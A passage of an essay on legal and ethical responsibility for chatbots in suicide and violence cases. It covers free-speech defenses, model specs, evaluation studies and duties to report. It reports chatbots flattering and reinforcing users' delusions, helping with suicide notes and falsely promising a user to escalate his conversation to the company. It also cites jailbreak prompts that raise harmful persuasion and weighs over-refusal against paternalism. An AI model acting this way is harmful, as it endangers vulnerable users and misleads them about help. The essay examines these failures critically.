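The argument from listeners' rights is less convincing as a defense to every lawsuit. The right belongs to users, and in the suicide cases a company invokes it against a dead user's family. Other users also have an interest in the outcome, because a large award might make companies refuse to discuss suicide with anyone. But it is hard to think of a user with an interest in being told to hide his despair from his parents. Lemley and Henderson themselves, in their article with Hashimoto, argue against both blanket immunity for AI and broad liability.

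Plaintiffs' lawyers argue that chatbot output isn't speech, or that they are suing over the company's conduct instead. In June 2026, the plaintiffs in a suit over a Gemini user's suicide, apparently the Gavalas case, asked a federal judge not to dismiss it. "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all," they wrote, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). They added that Google's deliberate design choices don't turn a computer's output into protected expression. In the Florida State suit, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

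The claim about design is much stronger than the claim that the output isn't speech, because a flaw such as a missing age check is a defect whatever the chatbot says. Social media cases offer some support. In August 2026 a court considered challenges by Google, Meta and TikTok to a California law against addictive feeds for minors. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which had supported the law, reported that the judge sided with the state and rejected broad arguments that such features are protected speech. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, though, because a feed arranges other people's posts and a chatbot's design appears mostly in the sentences it writes.

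Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, thinks calling the problem "design" changes nothing in a case like Garcia's, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. A court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few restrictions survive. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules that aren't aimed at the message, such as many privacy and disclosure rules. Lyons relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), where a soldier's father sued protesters for inflicting emotional distress with hateful anti-gay messages near his son's funeral, and the Supreme Court protected the protesters.

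Courts have often treated claims as being about speech even when plaintiffs said they were suing over something else. One family argued that Netflix had used its data to steer vulnerable children toward *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. Tone quotes the court: "Without the content, there would be no claim." In *McCollum v. CBS*, a similar case over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", a California court refused to hold musicians liable for the effect of their lyrics on troubled listeners. Volokh told a conference that chatbot communications should largely get the same protection as controversial music, according to Media Law Resource Center's *AI and Online Child Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference*.

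But Osbourne sang the same words to everyone. He didn't know that a particular listener was suicidal, and the song couldn't change when the listener described his plans. A chatbot is more like a person who has been talking with someone for weeks, and the law treats some conversations differently from publications. Tone accepts that a psychiatrist who advised a patient to harm himself could be liable, and that courts distinguish a stranger who explains in general terms how people commit crimes from one who coaches a man through robbing a specific bank.

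Dobson Santiago proposes that judges ignore the label and ask whether a claim targets ideas or the system's design. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever is printed on it, but a chatbot designed to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language is harder to classify, because the defect is what it tells him.

One test is to imagine the same design with a harmless subject. If a chatbot can't recognize that a user is a child, or keeps a conversation going after its own software has flagged a crisis, the design is faulty whether the subject is suicide or gardening. Sycophancy also counts as a design fault under this test, at least in part. A model that agrees with everything is badly made even if users ask it only about gardening, so a rule against training it that way wouldn't single out any idea. A family would still have to show what the model said to prove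 that the design hurt someone. Using the words as evidence of a defect is different from punishing the opinion in them, but the difference is very small if the only thing wrong with the design is that one reply was cruel.

Some companies may also be able to invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what other people post. Henderson and colleagues conclude that whether it covers AI depends on how the system works. The defense is stronger for a program that only quotes existing web pages than for one that composes its own sentences, because it is easier to show that somebody else wrote the words. The programs in the lawsuits appear to have composed their replies, so the defense is weak there. A federal court in Oregon has also held that Section 230 didn't block design claims against Omegle, a chat service that randomly paired children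 with adults, because the defect was in the pairing, which happened before anyone wrote anything.

### What may be punished and what is wrong to say

The reasons for protecting speech are mostly reasons for limiting the government. Officials make mistakes, protect their friends and punish opinions they dislike, and people who fear a lawsuit say less than they should. A man who accuses his grieving brother of causing their mother's death may commit no offense, and we should probably be glad that no prosecutor can charge him, but he has still done something terrible.

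Similarly, in Scanlon's bank example, even if the law can't punish a man for arguing a friend into a robbery, the friend's wife can still blame him. In Blomberg's example, Stringer told Omar the truth so that Omar would kill, yet he may have said nothing a state could ban. A chatbot's reply could also meet every legal test for protected speech and still be one that no decent adviser would give.

The law also prohibits some speech that is morally acceptable, though less often. Someone who truthfully answers a dying friend's question about ending her life may break a law against assisting suicide, even though many people would think he had acted well.

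The First Amendment also doesn't require a company to leave its chatbot unchanged. It restricts the government, and OpenAI and Google are private firms. They choose how their models answer every time they train them. If Google trained Gemini never to tell users that their relatives are foreign agents, it would not violate anyone's right to free speech.

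## What a model should and should not say

Adam Raine's parents suggest the standard of a trusted human, which is a good starting point for deciding what a model should say. But when a user claims that a neighbor is poisoning someone, the model has only the user's word for it, while a friend often knows whether the neighbor is dangerous. A friend also answers one person, whereas a company that trains a model to answer a question in a certain way is deciding how to answer everyone who asks it, including the few who mean harm.

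### Weighing a reply

Suppose engineers are deciding whether a model should hold back a certain reply. Let p be the chance that the user is about to do serious harm, H the badness of that harm, e the chance that holding back the reply would prevent it, and C the cost of holding it back from a harmless user. Holding it back does more good than harm when

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C.

The table applies this to invented numbers. In this example, a death counts as a million times as bad as refusing to answer an ordinary factual question, so H is 1,000,000 and C for that refusal is 1.

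| What the model does | C | e | Worth doing when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't urge the user to attack his neighbor | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Doesn't agree that the neighbor is poisoning him | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Asks why he wants a freely available fact | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Refuses to give him the fact | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

Other numbers would move the thresholds, but most plausible ones would leave the rows in the same order.

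A model should never urge anyone to seriously harm himself or others, or praise a plan to do so. Harmless users lose nothing when it declines. The rule applies whether or not the user is a competent adult. A competent adult may bear most of the blame for what he does, but the model can't be sure that the user is one, and he loses nothing if the model wrongly assumes he isn't.

Withholding agreement is harder when a user thinks someone is out to get them, because some of these users are right. A woman who writes that her former husband is tracking her phone may well be right. The model can't know, but it can explain how to check the phone and how to reach a domestic violence service, which helps her if she is right and doesn't hurt him if she is wrong. A model can therefore take a fear seriously without confirming the accusation, and it shouldn't affirm a belief that makes a specific person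 a target. Blaming the woman downstairs is more dangerous than believing that drug companies are poisoning everyone, because it gives the user a particular person to confront.

A model should usually give a freely available fact to anyone who asks. If one in a million students who ask when their union is busiest is planning an attack, that is a hundredth of the 1 in 10,000 needed to justify refusing. But among people who also ask about weapons, punishments for school shooters and media attention, as Phoenix Ikner reportedly did, the share planning an attack is surely far above 1 in 10,000. A model should then stop answering the practical questions, even though most of the people it refuses may be writing essays.

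Signs that a user's judgment is failing raise both p and e. "Trust your instincts" is decent advice for someone choosing between two jobs, but it is dangerous for a man who has hardly slept for four nights and thinks strangers are sending him signals, because his instincts are misleading him and he is in no state to question them. As such signs accumulate, a model should flatter less, stop playing along and disagree more plainly. It should take similar care with a child. A diagnosis alone doesn't call for this care, so if someone mentions that she has schizophrenia and asks about her tax return, the model should simply answer her question.

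These rules do not restrict most conversation about death and violence. A model can give a student the best arguments for a right to die, explain how Nazi propagandists won people over, or write a convincing cult leader for a novelist, who knows that the character's speech is meant to persuade his followers in the story. But if a boy has said that he wants to die and asks for a story in which someone with his name, at his school, finds peace by dying, the story could persuade the boy himself. Mathias Habib's father alleges something close to this involving the deaths of the Stoics, which would be a suitable subject for a seminar.

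A suicidal person should also be able to talk honestly with a model about wanting to die. Psychiatrists have found no good evidence that asking people about suicidal thoughts makes those thoughts worse, so a model can ask about them, listen to the answer and ask again.

Finally, a model shouldn't misrepresent what it can do. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. After nearly a month, Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging this belief and wanted to report it. ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. Adler lists this among several false promises. In a crisis, such a promise could lead to a death, because someone who thinks help is coming has less reason to call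 for it.

### One conversation and three possible replies

In a hypothetical case, Leo, a 34-year-old user, has been writing to a chatbot at night for two weeks about headaches and a strange smell in his bedroom. He says he sleeps about three hours a night. At two in the morning, he writes that his downstairs neighbor, Graham, is pumping something through the vents, that he is going down there to make Graham stop, and that he needs to hear he isn't crazy.

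The model could refuse by saying, "I can't help with this. If you or someone else is in danger, contact emergency services." This doesn't encourage a harmful act, and Leo might call. But he would still be just as frightened and certain, and he would have lost the only one he was talking to. He may even decide that Graham has turned the chatbot against him too.

The model could agree: "You're not crazy. You noticed what everyone else ignored, and you've put up with it long enough." This is by far the worst of the three replies, because it confirms the user's belief that Graham is a poisoner, and "long enough" amounts to praise for going downstairs. Yet a filter for violent words would not catch it, and an American court might well hold that the First Amendment protects every sentence.

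Or the model could stay in the conversation and disagree: "Two weeks of bad sleep and a smell you can't explain would scare anyone. I don't think Graham is poisoning you, and I was wrong if I made it sound likely. Please don't go down there tonight. If your head hurts now, go outside, call the fire department, and ask them to test the air. Are you thinking of hurting him? Who could you phone while you wait?"

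The advice about the fire department is sensible whether or not Leo is deluded. A faulty boiler can fill a flat with carbon monoxide, which causes headaches, and if the air is clean, Leo is at least outside with other people on the way. The reply expresses sympathy for his fear without endorsing his explanation. It includes a direct question about violence, so that the next reply can depend on his answer.

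Some clinicians would phrase the disagreement more gently, since arguing with a delusion can entrench it. Leo might still close the app and go downstairs, but he will have heard one clear reason not to, from a source he trusted enough to ask.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how it wants its model Claude to behave. The company calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, and concedes that Claude might not always live up to that vision.

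In the chapter on *Avoiding harm*, Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it volunteers than for what someone has asked it to produce. Anthropic also treats harm that Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that happens through another person's free action. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught lockpicking to a student who later broke into one.

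By these distinctions, the factual answers that OpenAI describes in the Florida State case deserve the most leniency, because the user asked for them and any harm came through his act. The alleged advice to Raine about leaving a sign deserves much less, at least if he only stated his intention and ChatGPT objected without being asked.

The distinction between direct and facilitated harm needs more care. A chatbot's words almost always do harm through somebody else's act, so even urging a man to kill would count as facilitated harm, the milder kind. The distinction still works if facilitated harm requires the other person's act to be free. A user who is fourteen, psychotic or in a temporary crisis acts less freely, which excuses the model less. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the vulnerability of the people involved. It asks Claude to imagine a message arriving from a thousand different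 users and to choose the best way of answering all of them, which is roughly the calculation in the table.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it has revised several times. Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version included rules headed "Do not encourage self-harm" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", along with one against facilitating or encouraging illicit behavior. OpenAI published these rules about two months before Raine died, so if his parents' account is right, ChatGPT did what OpenAI had publicly said it should not do. The failure was then in training the model to follow the rules, and the rules are evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger.

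OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) states that a model could do harm simply by obeying, for example by giving instructions for self-harm or advice that helps someone carry out a violent act. No user or outside developer can override the rules that OpenAI calls "root" rules. In this version, OpenAI also extended its rule on self-harm to cover delusion and mania, so the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs.

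OpenAI tells the model not to let its earlier messages influence how it interprets the rules, so forty replies that treated a conspiracy as real do not justify another. OpenAI also explains that when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know this has happened. If the software has dropped a suicidal message from March, the model can hardly take it into account.

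The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. One of them, minimizing harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This addition is useful for cases like Stein-Erik Soelberg's. None of the model's public messages urged him to do anything, but a killing was one foreseeable result of the model agreeing that his mother was a poisoner.

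In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the old one line by line and finds them similar in philosophy. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Outsiders can test whether a model has kept a rule more easily than whether it has good character. But nobody can write a rule for every case like Leo's, and a model that cared what happened to Graham might not need one.

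### Europe's ban on manipulation

In the European Union, part of this is law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned the use of AI systems that rely on subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead him to a decision he would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him or someone else. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

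A regulator therefore has to prove two causal links, from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. The second is easier to prove because the harm only has to be "reasonably likely", so nobody has to have died. The first has to meet the but-for test again. Krook mentions a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself and join it in heaven. The newspaper La Libre quoted his widow in 2023: "Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here." The Act had not yet passed, but a regulator would now have to prove almost exactly what she said, and that would be no easier in Brussels than in San Francisco. A regulator does have an advantage over a family because it can challenge a technique that a company uses on thousands of people, so it might rely on experiments that couldn't settle one man's case.

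The word "purposefully" is another obstacle. Under the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended significant harm. But a company will reply that it never set out to manipulate anyone, because sycophancy is largely a by-product of training on people's ratings. A second ban in Article 5 may fit the chatbot cases better. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it doesn't mention purposeful techniques. A regulator would still have to show that the system materially distorted the person's behavior in a harmful way.

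Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over long conversations. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but each exchange can seem insignificant. The Act also relies heavily on telling people when they are dealing with an AI, and Krook points to evidence that such labels can increase a user's trust.

### Whether models follow such rules

The rule against urging harm applies whether or not anyone is persuaded, so a test of it should look for attempts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal et al., 2025) describes such a test. One AI system was told to persuade another, which played the listener, over several turns, and an automated judge decided whether the persuader had made an attempt. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as joining a terrorist group. Many leading models often attempted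 persuasion on harmful topics, and prompts written to defeat their safeguards could make them do so more often. The models in this test were told to persuade, whereas Raine's parents describe a chatbot that drifted into encouraging their son.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied situations closer to those in the lawsuits. They collected 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide in which a chatbot had played a part. From these they generated 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In one scenario, an adult rather like Leo feared that his neighbors were persecuting him, and a chatbot accepted the threat as real and suggested being proactive. In each scenario the simulated user got steadily worse, following stages that clinicians have described.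 The researchers had GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale reply to the simulated users.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classified 53 percent of 139,808 replies as making further harm less likely, 37 percent as making it more likely and 10 percent as making no real difference. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made matters worse more than 70 percent of the time. The models also tended to do worse with elderly users.

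The 37 percent figure combines results from four quite different models, so it isn't a failure rate for ChatGPT or any other product. The judge saw each reply with a description of the scenario but without the earlier conversation, so it could identify a reply that was bad in itself but could not easily tell when a mildly agreeable reply was one of a long series.

The largest test so far, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, compared old models with new ones. It covered 77 model versions from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. The researchers wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult, and ran more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 kinds of behavior that the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

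Newer models did far better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI had earlier reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an update of 3 October 2025, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent.

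This is a large improvement, and it weakens any claim that sycophancy is unavoidable in chatbots. The rates also range from 2 to 36 percent, and if one developer can reach 2 percent, another will find it hard to argue that 36 percent was the best anyone could do.

But even 2 percent isn't negligible. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If they resembled Transluce's simulated users, a 2 percent rate would mean about 11,000 people a week. The real number is probably lower, since Transluce chose hard cases.

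The remaining failures tend to occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. The models seem to have learned to avoid encouraging suicide better than they have learned to recognize when a story is about the user.

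Transluce tested the models mostly through the API that software developers use, and could not test GPT-4o as it had behaved inside ChatGPT. This may matter little for current models, because Transluce found their consumer versions generally no safer, apart from banners listing crisis resources. The short length of the test conversations is a more serious limitation. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, across roughly a million messages in total, and the 2025 simulations averaged about 36. Brooks's conversation ran to a million words. Because a model computes each reply from the messages before it, good behavior over a few dozen messages is limited evidence of how it will behave at message 2,000.

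### Abandonment and paternalism

Many people object that a cautious chatbot abandons people who have nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her parents, her best friend or her therapist, as NPR reported in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If ChatGPT had refused to discuss them, she might have told one of these people, or nobody. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in a 2025 New York Times essay that ChatGPT had advised her daughter to get professional help and had also helped her improve her farewell note.

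The objection is right about flat refusals. If refusing to talk makes a desperate person more likely to act, then e in the formula is negative, and no value of p can justify the refusal. The three Nigerian patients felt worse after a chatbot seemed to reject them, which suggests that this can happen. OpenAI's October 2025 rule that a model should "default to inaction" when two root principles conflict is poor guidance in a crisis, because not responding can also do harm. Anthropic has made a better choice about one feature. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude can end conversations with persistently abusive users, but won't do so if the user seems at risk of harming himself or others.

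The objection doesn't show that the chatbot should go along with the plan, because it can decline to polish a farewell note and still stay in the conversation and ask about the note. A chatbot that listens endlessly can also make it easier for the user to tell no one else. The chatbot should keep trying to find someone who could be with the user in person, and keep asking even after the user has said no once.

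Caution can also turn into paternalism. Competent adults climb dangerous mountains, refuse chemotherapy and give their savings to cults, and they are entitled to a direct answer without a lecture or a hotline number. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept this to some extent. Anthropic wants Claude to generally favor the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. OpenAI warns in the October 2026 Spec against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out that the user may regret an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about what he will later think as his decision. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people when they are being foolish, then let them go ahead.

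Most safety tests involve only users in crisis, so they can't detect when a model wrongly treats everyone as a patient. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers ordinary troubles such as a difficult relationship. A test like that could show whether a model became safer by acting in ways that users who aren't in crisis find tiresome.

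Respect for autonomy is a good reason to answer a climber, but it doesn't justify helping Leo, because Graham hasn't agreed to anything. The hardest cases are those where the danger is to the user and the choice might be settled or might be a symptom of distress. If a woman with terminal cancer asks about assisted dying where it is legal, the model should give her accurate information, including about pain relief, without pushing her either way. If a man asks the same question two days after his girlfriend left him, the model should talk with him about the breakup. A model will sometimes mistake one case for the other. An unnecessary question would briefly irritate the woman, but she could still get her answer afterwards.

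## When the company should watch, interrupt or report

A company can fail people even if all of its model's replies are good. Suppose the model gives Leo the best possible reply, and he closes the app and goes downstairs anyway. The model can do nothing more, because it only answers messages. If Leo says he is going to hurt Graham, no reply to Leo will warn Graham. The company has two weeks of Leo's conversations, probably an email address or phone number for him, and employees who could call the police.

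American law usually doesn't require people to act when they learn that someone may harm another person. Someone who hears a stranger in a bar threaten to kill his wife has no legal duty to warn her or call the police. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, the best known being that between psychotherapists and their patients.

### A therapist's duty to a stranger

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a university psychologist, that he intended to kill a young woman when she came back from abroad. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to do nothing further to confine Poddar.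 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the man who killed her. A therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else. The therapist might, for example, warn the victim or call the police. The defendants objected that patients won't speak freely without confidentiality. The court answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

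Much of this reasoning fits chatbots. People tell ChatGPT things they hide from everyone they know, so OpenAI may be the only one able to learn of a threat. It also matters little that OpenAI never offered ChatGPT as therapy, because a therapist's duty protects the person in danger even though that person never hired the therapist. Suzanne Adams was such a person if her son's private chats contained a threat against her.

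But a therapist has a few dozen patients, meets them in person and can ask another question next week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and in nearly every conversation no employee has formed a judgment about the user. No profession has an agreed standard for what a reviewer should conclude from a transcript.

California's courts have also kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in county custody had said he would kill some young child in his neighborhood if released. The county released him and he killed a five-year-old, but the state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he hadn't threatened an identifiable victim. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for not telling parents their daughter was suicidal. So *Tarasoff* would be of little help to the Raines even if judges treated OpenAI as a therapist.

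A duty that depends on what employees have read also gives companies a reason not to read anything. Plaintiffs sometimes claim negligent undertaking, which relies on the rule that someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it carefully. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim. But a company that never monitored anyone hasn't undertaken anything, so this rule, too, puts the greatest burden on companies that try to protect users. Legislators could remove the incentive by requiring every large chatbot company to look for certain dangers.

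### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged conversations by Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. She had described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees thought they showed that she intended real violence, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Jay Edelson's law firm that also draws on the Journal, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. It says the company's leaders decided against it and banned her instead. OpenAI's policy was to call the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

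Police say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was eighteen, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school and killed an educational assistant and five students aged twelve and thirteen before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports these events, citing the Guardian. OpenAI discovered her second account only after the authorities had published her name, and then gave the account to the police.

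OpenAI may well have applied its rule correctly. In June, the user described shootings but mentioned no date, so the risk wasn't obviously imminent, and the attack came eight months later. If OpenAI did apply the rule correctly, the rule was at fault. Imminence is a sensible condition for sending officers to break down a door, but it is too strict a condition for suggesting that officers talk to someone. The ban was also an odd response to someone some reviewers thought dangerous, because it stopped her from using that account but also ended the company's best view of what she was thinking.

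Hindsight may make her messages look clearer than they were. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Outsiders also don't know how many equally alarming accounts the same reviewers saw that led to no violence. The employees who wanted to call the police were plainly right if there were five such accounts, but the decision was much harder if there were fifty thousand.

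On 21 September, British Columbia filed a suit over the shooting in federal court in San Francisco, adding to the 37 already filed. The province wants money for costs such as mental health care and a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to Bot Mutiny, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the Journal.

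If that is true, the case resembles *Tarasoff* more closely than any other chatbot case does. In *Tarasoff*, Moore thought a man was dangerous, and his superior stopped the staff from acting. OpenAI could not say that it missed the warning signs among millions of unread messages, because its employees had read them. It could still point out that the employees weren't therapists and that, as far as the public knows, Van Rootselaar hadn't named a victim. The second point has little moral force, because police can talk to a teenager and ask about guns in the house without knowing whom she might shoot.

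OpenAI announced changes sixteen days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would report the account it had banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are.

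According to the letter, some of the work on the criteria was done "several months ago", probably before the shooting. If OpenAI had reviewed its earlier bans when it relaxed the rule, it might have reported her in time.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, explains the process. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers read the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They pass a small number of cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is nearly the same as before, so the change is in how much evidence reviewers need before they apply it, which outsiders can't easily check.

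### One right flag in a thousand

After Tumbler Ridge, it is tempting to say that OpenAI should report every worrying account. Some invented numbers show what that would involve. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and one in a million, or 900 people, is planning an attack. The company's detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which would be remarkably good. It then flags

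900 × 0.99 = 891 people who are planning an attack, and

899,999,100 × 0.001 ≈ 900,000 people who aren't.

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The detector is unlikely to flag any given harmless user, but there are so many harmless users that false flags far outnumber correct ones.

Human reviewers can remove most of the mistaken flags. Suppose they uphold 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the mistaken ones, and a second group then reviews the upheld flags with the same accuracy.

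| | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | 899,999,100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 891 | 900,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upheld by one reviewer | 802 | 9,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Upheld by two reviewers | 722 | 90 | 8 in 9 |

At ten minutes per account, the first review alone would take about 3,750 people a full working week. Strangers would also read the private conversations of 900,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

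The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. Both read the same text, so a thriller writer whose murderer convinced the first reviewer will probably convince the second. If they always agree, the share stays at one in twelve. Reviewers are good at clearing the history student and the man complaining about a video game, but they can't tell from the text whether someone who writes convincingly about a shooting owns a gun. A second review helps much more if the reviewer also sees something new, such as the user's other conversations or his answer when the model asks what he means.

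Review also can't catch the nine planners whom the software missed, and reviewers would dismiss some of those it flagged. With two reviewers, 178 of the 900 planners would go unreported. Review also can't identify someone who never mentions his plan to a chatbot.

Suicide is a different problem because the danger is much more common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and both the models and the number of users have changed since.

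At the same rate, 900 million users would include 1.35 million who showed these signs. The detector in the example would correctly flag about 1,337,000 of them and wrongly flag about 899,000 other users, so roughly 60 percent of its flags would be right. But a correct flag means only that someone has shown signs of planning suicide, and most of these people won't attempt it that week. No company could have staff call everyone flagged, and no police force could visit them all. Whatever a company does for everyone it flags must do little harm when the flag is wrong.

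### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, makes some of these measures compulsory for companies that offer companion chatbots. The law defines these as chatbots that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's "social needs" and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. The company must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual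 conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the larger of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will measure how often the software displayed a hotline, but not whether anyone called it.

*Emma v. Google*, which a North Carolina couple filed in California at the start of November 2026, is one of the first suits to use the law. It may not be the first, because the earlier *Lines* complaint against OpenAI also alleges negligence under California's business code, which contains SB 243. Emma, a pseudonym, is thirteen. AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on the laptop it gave her, but not Google's search engine, which includes a chatbot called AI Mode.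 Her parents say they didn't know she had access to a chatbot.

According to the complaint, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), Emma had no history of mental illness when she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her parents allege that it convinced her she had serious psychological disorders, answered questions about ways to die, coached her on hiding her distress from her family and helped her plan her funeral. She once asked it, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions", according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her parents' lawyers.

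On 17 March, monitoring software the school had bought from another company flagged a document titled "Funeral". The lawyers say the alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still on the alert list by mistake. The counselor's warning reached Emma's parents. Her mother, who was away, logged in to the school account and watched her daughter writing a suicide note, and her father got to her in time. The complaint says Google's products never issued an alert. Google told AFP it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously, and it argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm.

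One obstacle to the claim under SB 243 is that the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as "productivity and analysis related to source information", and Google can argue that AI Mode is a search tool. But a girl who sends a search engine thousands of messages a month isn't using it only for research. *Adam's Law*, by two lawyers at ZwillGen (Eichen and Leong, 2026), points out that the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker intended, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that AI companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their main products.

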